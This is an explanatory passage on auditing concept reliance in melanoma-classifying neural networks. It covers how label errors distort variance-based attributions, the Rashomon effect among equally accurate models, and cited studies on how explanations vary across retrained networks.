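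Label errors can make an unused concept look like the main one. Suppose the score is 2 × marking, rulers have a correlation of 0.9 with markings, and the marking labels contain the same errors. PMVD, which should give an unused concept nothing, gives the ruler 82% of the explained variance, and LMG gives it 60%. A test of whether rulers matter once the marking labels are known would also give a false positive, because rulers help predict markings missing from the labels. Adding images would not correct this result and would make it more statistically significant.

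An auditor can check for labeling errors by having two people label some of the images independently. If their errors are unrelated and equally common, the correlation between their labels, here 0.64, is the square of each person's correlation with the truth. The auditor can use this to correct the estimated correlations before dividing the variance. The correction fails if both people make the same mistakes, for instance because faint ink is hard to see.

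### Networks that are equally accurate but use different concepts

Retraining a network can also change which concepts it uses. Suppose markings and rulers have a correlation of 0.95 and each appears in a fifth of the images. One network diagnoses melanoma whenever there is a marking, and another whenever there is a ruler. Although the networks use different concepts, their diagnoses differ on only 16 of 1,000 images, so their accuracies differ by at most 1.6 percentage points.

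This difference is real, and an audit should report it. PMVD gives the marking 100% of the credit in the first network and 0% in the second, while LMG gives it 55% and 45%. Two networks that use entirely different concepts would look almost the same in an LMG audit, and an auditor might mistake this similarity for evidence that the result is reliable.

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues studied how correlation affects what networks learn. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 grid cells and gave each cell its own contribution to the output, so they knew the right explanation for every map. They used nine levels of correlation between cells and four sizes of training set. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights,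 360 in all.

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlations did not make the explanations less accurate on average, but they made accuracy vary much more, with some explanations close to the correct one and others far from it. With a million maps, the networks learned nearly the right function even when the correlations were strong, and this variation mostly disappeared.

Krell and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences between the networks rather than to errors in the explanations. They tested whether replacing the cells marked as important in an explanation changed the output more than replacing other cells. The explanations did about equally well on this test at every level of correlation. Agreement also improved considerably when the researchers combined neighbouring cells into blocks of four, as expected if the networks had learned to rely on different cells in the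 same small area.

They suggest that when nobody knows the right answer, agreement among retrained networks can indicate whether explanations are close to it. In their data, explanations did get closer to the right answer as agreement rose. But "right" here means faithful to the function that generated the training data. If every melanoma photograph in the training data showed a ruler, ten retrained networks might all use the ruler, and their agreement would show that this shortcut is easy to learn.

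Concept bottleneck models show similar differences. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten models from different random starting points on skin-lesion photographs with 139 concepts. They kept the models whose combined error rate for diagnoses and concepts was within 3 percentage points of the best model's, and listed each model's ten most important concepts. Together, the lists contained 36 different concepts, whereas perfect agreement would have produced ten. When the researchers trained models to represent the concepts differently, the total rose to 57.

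These numbers probably overstate the differences. A language model proposed the concepts, and with 139 of them for only seven diagnoses, many are likely to be near-synonyms. Two models that respond to the same feature could then have different top-ten lists.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied three sources of randomness in training one at a time across 100 networks: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights shared fewer of their most important inputs than networks that differed only in example order or dropout, even when the networks gave the same answer. The three sources differed less on images. Apicella and colleagues caution that a low overlap does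 not prove that networks work differently, and they recommend reporting how much importances vary across networks along with the average.

### Importance across all good models

Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes studying a variable's importance across the whole set. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that the researcher calculates the variable's importance in each model and reports the range. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the marking's range would be 0% to 100% if the set included every model within 1.6 percentage points of the best.

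Such a range can be unreliable. Donnelly and Katta (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that both the number of good models and the range of importance changed considerably when they resampled a single dataset. They propose combining results from many resampled datasets.

The range shows whether an accurate model could do without the marking, so it describes the prediction problem. That is useful to a scientist studying melanoma, but it doesn't tell a hospital what its own network does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This is a serious limitation for a scientist but not for the hospital, because that member is the one diagnosing its patients. Since the audit covers only that member, it no longer applies once the developer retrains the network.

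A developer can also use the differences to choose an accurate network that relies less on shortcuts. Feng and colleagues recommend this but warn against picking a favourable model after the fact. The danger is greatest when the audit is noisy. If ten networks rely equally on rulers, one may still have the lowest estimated share because of estimation error, so the developer should audit the chosen network again on new images.

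To tell whether two networks really differ, an auditor should score both on the same images with the same labels. Each bootstrap sample then gives a share for each network, and the auditor can calculate an interval for the difference. This removes much of the sampling error, because a chance excess of photographs with both concepts affects both audits. It does not remove errors from missing concepts or bad labels, and under LMG a large difference in what the networks use may still look small. The auditor can avoid these problems by adding a ruler to the same photographs and comparing how much each network's score changes, provided the edited photographs are realistic.
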